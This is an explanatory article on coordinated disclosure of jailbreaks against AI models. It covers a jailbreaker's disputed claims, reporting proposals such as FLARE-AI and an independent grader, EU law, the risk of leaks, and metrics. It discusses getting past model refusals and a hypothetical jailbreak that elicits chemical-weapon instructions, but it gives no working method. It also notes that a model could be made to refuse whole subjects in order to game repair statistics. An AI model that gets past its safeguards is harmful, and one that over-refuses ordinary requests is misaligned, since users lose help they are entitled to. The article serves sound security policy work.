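Pliny the Liberator is known for doing the opposite of what these programmes ask. According to the technology podcast Latent Space, he complained that Anthropic's 2025 public jailbreak contest had a faulty website, an automated judge that made errors, and shifting goals. He wanted the contest's data made open and did not take part in the $30,000 bounty. In June 2026 he posted screenshots of what he presented as a jailbreak of Fable 5, along with its alleged internal instructions. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that he had not jailbroken its safety systems. It said he had only got past the model's conversational refusals, which it described as possible with nearly all models, and had not obtained serious help with weapons or cyberattacks.

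In July he said that he had a universal jailbreak and would withhold it.

Coordinated disclosure requires the finder to tell the maker. Withholding a jailbreak from everybody leaves the model as vulnerable as it was, so it does not show that the open publishers are accepting the norm. The June dispute also shows that silence can hurt a finder who depends on reputation, since nobody outside can check a jailbreak that stays private.

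Fear of the government is at least as plausible a motive. Weeks earlier, officials had taken Fable 5 away from all its users over one narrow jailbreak, and AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* reports that they then restricted access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A person who wants the public to have powerful models could conclude that his next post might lead officials to take away another one. The finder might also have judged this jailbreak too dangerous to share, as he had with some earlier ones, or wanted to keep using a method that the maker would block once it was public.

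A single decision made in the month Fable came back could reflect either of these motives, though they would lead to different behaviour later. Someone who has accepted the norm would report the next jailbreak to the model's maker and publish it after the fix, whether or not any official was watching. But someone who fears a shutdown would keep quiet until the threat passed, then start posting again.

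## What a reporting system for AI models would need

Some people who study AI flaws think that telling the maker first is a sound rule for AI models, and that more finders would follow it if doing so were easier. They say its failures arise because there is no common form for reports, few contact addresses get a response, and nobody passes reports from one company to the next. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that fixing this "requires no technical breakthrough", only coordination and the will to act.

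They are probably right about reports that never reach anyone. A better channel might have gotten Barton-Cooper's unanswered report to an engineer at xAI. But a channel can't slow down the next person who finds the flaw or keep a fix working, so rebuilding the reporting system helps only when disclosure fails because the right people never receive the report.

### A standard report and a centre to route it

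*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre and 33 co-authors, set out the first detailed plan. According to the summary by Longpre and Appel, finders would fill in a standard flaw report that identifies the system, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and names the policies the flaw violates. Makers would publish rules of engagement for outside testers and promise not to take legal action unless there was evidence that a tester had broken them.

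A new Disclosure Coordination Center would send each report to everyone who might have to act on it, which could include the model's developer, the companies that host the model, the sites that distribute it and the makers of apps built on it. Someone who finds a flaw can't easily compile this list, because companies often build a model into a product without telling the public. The center would also decide how long to wait before publication and handle requests for more time. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* adds that the plan would let outsiders track whether and how makers dealt with the flaws.

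### How FLARE-AI works

FLARE-AI, released as a demonstration in July 2026, provides the form and part of the routing. Before building it, Longpre and colleagues compared twelve existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations. The existing forms had 7 to 53 fields, and only three systems let the finder stay anonymous. Finders wanted short forms, while the people who receive reports wanted detail. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms.

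A finder using FLARE-AI first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the last answer is yes, the site refuses the report and directs the finder to the proper authorities, because possessing the evidence can be a crime. The other two answers determine the type of report and which questions come next. The finder must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30.

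The site turns the answers into a file that other organisations' software can read, and suggests recipients based on the models and the type of flaw. The finder chooses among them, or downloads the file and sends it directly. FLARE-AI keeps no copy by default.

FLARE-AI is fairly closely linked to CERT/CC. Two of the paper's authors work at CERT, and the tool can convert a report into the format that CERT/CC uses. Flaws that affect many makers are supposed to go into CERT/CC's process for coordinating several companies at once. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe FLARE-AI as already routing reports directly into that process. But Zhu and colleagues said at the launch that the tool delivered reports to only a few unnamed organisations that had agreed to receive them, and that they were still building the other connections. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped with the design, but that doesn't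 mean they had all agreed to accept its reports.

Tests so far have checked whether people can use the form. Security researchers tried prototypes by reporting real flaws they had found earlier, and the team fixed what confused them. For example, it added an "unknown" option for finders who can't tell which model a product runs on. Nobody has measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs, which Longpre and colleagues leave to future research.

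### One jailbreak, three makers

Suppose a finder discovers a jailbreak that makes three companies' models give instructions for building a chemical weapon. Two of the companies, Alder and Birch, run their models on their own servers. The third, Cedar, has released an open-weight model.

The finder opens FLARE-AI and answers that the flaw has caused no harm yet but could be used by a malicious person, so the site prepares a vulnerability report. The finder lists the three models, their versions, and whether the attack went through a website or a programming interface, since the filters may differ. The finder then explains the method and gives its success rate, perhaps 8 attempts in 20 on Alder's model, 15 on Birch's and all 20 on Cedar's. The finder leaves out the weapon instructions and offers to show them to a qualified expert.

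The finder also states when they plan to publish. Recipients told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know this to decide which reports to handle first, but of the existing forms, only CERT/CC's and Google's included this question.

At the last step, the site suggests sending the report to the three makers, to CERT/CC and to some public databases of AI incidents. The finder would be wise to wait until the embargo ends before sending it to the databases. In the July version, the finder would probably have to send several copies by hand. A finder bound by a confidentiality agreement with Alder might have to stop here.

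The makers start on repairs once FLARE-AI's work is done. Suppose Alder blocks the attack in four days and Birch takes five weeks. If the finder published the method as soon as Alder had finished, Birch's model would be exposed for a month, so somebody has to hold all three companies to one date. CERT/CC could do this with its usual 45-day limit. Alder doesn't need to delay its repair until the others finish, because attackers can't study it the way they could study Chainguard's early PHP builds.

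Cedar can't repair the copies that people have downloaded, but it can warn the companies that host its model and ask Hugging Face, a large distributor of open-weight models, to offer a safer version. Some users will also have trained modified versions that Cedar doesn't know about. Longpre and colleagues say that handling flaws passed on in this way still needs future work.

On day 45 the finder can disclose that the jailbreak exists, which models it affected and how long each company took to respond. The prompts should stay private, because they will still work on old copies of Cedar's model. The report may be most useful to Cedar when it trains its next model.

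### An independent grader

FLARE-AI would have delivered the report, but Alder could still call the jailbreak trivial, and Birch could take five months instead of five weeks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want to limit that discretion. They propose four changes that makers could adopt now:

- Confidentiality agreements would cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but let finders describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Finders could always tell governments and other affected makers.
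- Each maker would publish its grading rules in enough detail for an outside expert to apply them. Ideally, finders could appeal to an independent expert. A maker could overrule the expert only with its leaders' approval, and would have to count the case in published statistics.
- Reporting channels would stay open all year and cover many kinds of harm, unlike campaigns that last a month or two.
- Makers would regularly share jailbreak data and methods of repair.

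Later, an independent body would take over much of this work. It would check finders' identities, grade reports by one standard, and tell all affected makers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. When the embargo ended, it would help finders publish their reports and would pay them from a fund that the makers finance. It would also publish how often each model was jailbroken, how seriously, and how long the repairs took.

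There is a strong case for an outside grader, because a company that advertises how well its model resisted testers has a reason to underrate a successful attack. But AI companies may gain influence over the grader if they fund it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve African evaluation projects and three joint tests by government AI safety institutes. Evaluators who designed a test but did not control the computing, money and model access it relied on never had more than partial independence. A jailbreak grader could be in the same position, because it needs accounts on the companies' models to check reports, and a company could close them. The grader would need guaranteed access, and funding that no single company could withdraw.

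AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluators that the AI Evaluator Forum issued in 2025, sets minimum conditions of this kind. Adan and colleagues summarise them as enough access to the model, enough time and computing power, freedom to choose methods and present results, and openness about how the evaluators did the work. The Forum's founders include Transluce, RAND and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) reports that the European AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose models, has endorsed the standard's key provisions.

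AEF-1 also requires evaluators to publish and follow a policy for disclosing the flaws they find. This requirement applies only to evaluators who adopt AEF-1, and makers can still ignore them, though evaluators have some leverage. Transluce says it may give no advance notice to a maker that offers no safe harbour or has a pattern of retaliating against researchers. The RFPolicy of 2000 put similar pressure on software companies.

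Makers may already share some information with each other. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has brokered an information-sharing agreement with its members, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They ask the Forum to publish how much its members use the agreement. Until it does, a finder can't assume that a flaw reported to one member will reach the others. If Cedar isn't a member, it may not benefit from the agreement at all.

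Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute have been more cautious about what a reporting programme can do. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* summarises their joint post, which the institute lists as *From bugs to bypasses*. The two agencies broadly welcomed programmes for reporting jailbreaks, but said that having one doesn't automatically make a model safer. They left several questions open:

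- What can AI companies borrow from other areas of cybersecurity?
- What incentives do finders need, and how open should programmes be?
- How should makers repair weak safeguards?
- How can companies work together on attacks that transfer between models?
- How should anyone judge severity without knowing where the model is in use?

The last question is difficult for any central grader because the same jailbreak might do little harm in a homework helper and a great deal in an agent that can order laboratory supplies. The body could grade what the model will do when jailbroken, but each company that builds a product on the model would have to work out what that means for its own customers.

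### What European law requires

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of digital products to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a maker must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a corrective measure becomes available. For severe security incidents, the first two deadlines are the same, and the final report is due within a month.

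Makers send these notifications to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through an online platform. Markovic (2026) confirmed in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* that the platform was running by 14 September. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* mentions separate rules on when the authorities may delay forwarding a notification. The Act does not apply in full until December 2027.

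It is unclear whether a jailbreak counts under the Act, partly because it is unclear which AI products the Act covers. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) gives apps and computer programs as examples of covered products. Online processing counts as part of a product that can't work without it, so a chatbot's phone app is more likely to be covered than a model that people reach only through a website.

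The second difficulty is the meaning of exploitation. Brombach (2026) explains in *CRA Reporting* that there must be reliable evidence that a malicious person has abused the flaw in a system without its owner's permission. A criminal who jailbreaks Alder's chatbot is misusing Alder's servers against its terms, which might qualify. Someone who jailbreaks Cedar's model on their own computer owns the system and needs no one else's permission. The definition therefore fits worst for models that people run on their own computers, whose flaws are also the hardest to repair.

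A maker could also argue that a jailbreak isn't a vulnerability, as several makers already do in their bounty rules. A prompt injection that steals a customer's files fits the Act much better.

The reporting duties in the EU's AI Act depend on harm. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, and a general chatbot usually isn't one. Article 55 is more relevant here because it requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. These are incidents that lead, directly or indirectly, to outcomes such as death, serious damage to health or property, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A jailbreak that could help someone poison a water supply would not be part of a serious incident until someone used it that way.

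In the imagined case, none of the three makers would have to tell the authorities on the day the finder's report arrived. If Birch found in its records three weeks later that a customer had used the method to get weapon instructions, the Cyber Resilience Act's 24-hour reporting deadline might start to run, but the AI Act would probably not apply until somebody got hurt. Because the deadline runs from when the maker learns of the exploitation, the rule gives Birch little reason to search its records.

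A voluntary standard, ETSI EN 304 223, comes closer to what finders need. Under it, organisations that develop or operate AI systems should publish a clear policy for reporting vulnerabilities, according to HackerOne's *Europe’s New AI Security Standard*. HackerOne, which sells help with such policies, expects the standard to influence audits and purchasing. But a company could presumably meet the standard with a policy that doesn't cover jailbreaks.

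### Too many reports

Making reports easier to send also makes it easier to send bad ones. If twelve makers each spend half an hour checking the same report, they spend six hours in total. At a hundred such reports a day, that work would take 75 full-time staff. An independent body that checked each report once would need about six. This favors central grading over automatic routing alone, which would leave every recipient to check the same reports.

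Jailbreak reports are easier to check automatically than the bug reports that overwhelmed curl's volunteers. If a report includes the prompt, a program can send it to the model twenty times and count how often it works. The program can also merge reports of attacks that the maker's latest fix already blocks, so specialists would see only new attacks that work. They would still have to decide whether the model's answers were dangerous, and few people can judge instructions for a chemical weapon.

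FLARE-AI can't do much of this sorting because it keeps no reports to compare. Security researchers warned its designers that copies of one report with slightly different prompts could flood the system. They suggested software that groups reports by meaning instead of exact wording. Each recipient would have to run this software separately unless a central body kept the reports.

The British agencies also warned that sorting reports could be expensive. They advised makers to deal with known weaknesses before opening a programme, and to give each conversation an identifier so that staff can find and repeat it. Now that search tools are cheap, makers should also run the public ones before opening a programme, or they will pay staff to read reports of flaws they could have found themselves in an afternoon.

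The two reform plans also differ on who can submit reports. FLARE-AI accepts anonymous reports, while Barton-Cooper and Gleave's body would check every finder's identity. The body could avoid turning away pseudonymous finders by requiring identification only for payment. Automatic checks could then remove junk reports.

### Many recipients, many leaks

Telling more makers about a flaw protects more users but also makes a leak more likely. Suppose each recipient has a 2 per cent chance of leaking the report during the embargo, independently of the others. The chance of a leak would be about 6 per cent with three recipients, 22 per cent with twelve, and 87 per cent with a hundred, which is roughly the number preparing for the PHP release. The 2 per cent is invented, but the risk would rise steeply at any similar rate.

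The added risk from sharing a jailbreak widely depends on how hard it is to find. If a second person finds it after 30 days on average, telling twelve recipients raises the chance that an outsider gets it during a 30-day embargo only from 63 to 71 per cent. For a flaw as hard to find as the ones RAND studied, nearly all the danger comes from leaks. Wide sharing is safest for the jailbreaks that are easiest to find. When a jailbreak is serious and hard to find, a coordinator should first test which models it affects and tell only their makers.

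A central store of reports would also be a target for attackers, as Moussouris warned about Gold Eagle. FLARE-AI avoids this problem by keeping no reports, but a body that grades reports, pays bounties and times repairs has to keep some records. It could keep the dates and grades permanently, delete most prompts once a repair has proved to last, and store a few prompts offline to test later versions of the model.

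### Figures worth publishing

Time-to-fix is the most useful figure that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose, but it is easy to get wrong. Suppose a maker receives ten jailbreak reports, fixes six in five days each and never fixes the other four. Its average time-to-fix is five days, although 40 per cent of the jailbreaks still work. The body should also publish the share still unfixed after 30, 60 and 90 days.

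A reporting system also has to decide when a flaw counts as fixed. Transluce sometimes withholds some attack prompts from the model's maker so that it can later check whether the repair covers more than the reported examples. An independent body could do the same, and stop the disclosure clock only when the repair blocks prompts the maker hasn't seen.

| Figure | What it would show | How it could mislead |
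|---|---|---|
| Share of jailbreaks unfixed after 30, 60 and 90 days | Whether makers use the embargo | A maker may block the reported wording and nothing else |
| Share of affected makers told within a week | Whether reports reach everyone who needs them | Nobody may have tested the less popular models |
| Share of reports that repeat an earlier one | How quickly finders repeat each other's work | One person may file the same flaw several times |
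| Share of jailbreaks that appeared in public first | Whether finders choose the private channel | Jailbreaks that finders keep to themselves don't appear |
| Embargoes that ended in a leak | Whether the recipients can keep a secret | A second finder can look like a leak |
| Harmless requests that each repair blocks | What the repair costs ordinary users | Makers may test it on unusually easy questions |

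The share of jailbreaks that appear in public first is a better test of a reporting system than the number reported. That share should fall if finders come to prefer reporting privately. The number reported is hard to interpret on its own, because it would rise if models became easier to jailbreak, but also if finders started to trust the channel.

The makers would have to supply the last figure in the table, since only they see ordinary traffic. Without it, a company could rank well on time-to-fix by responding to every report by making its model refuse the whole subject.
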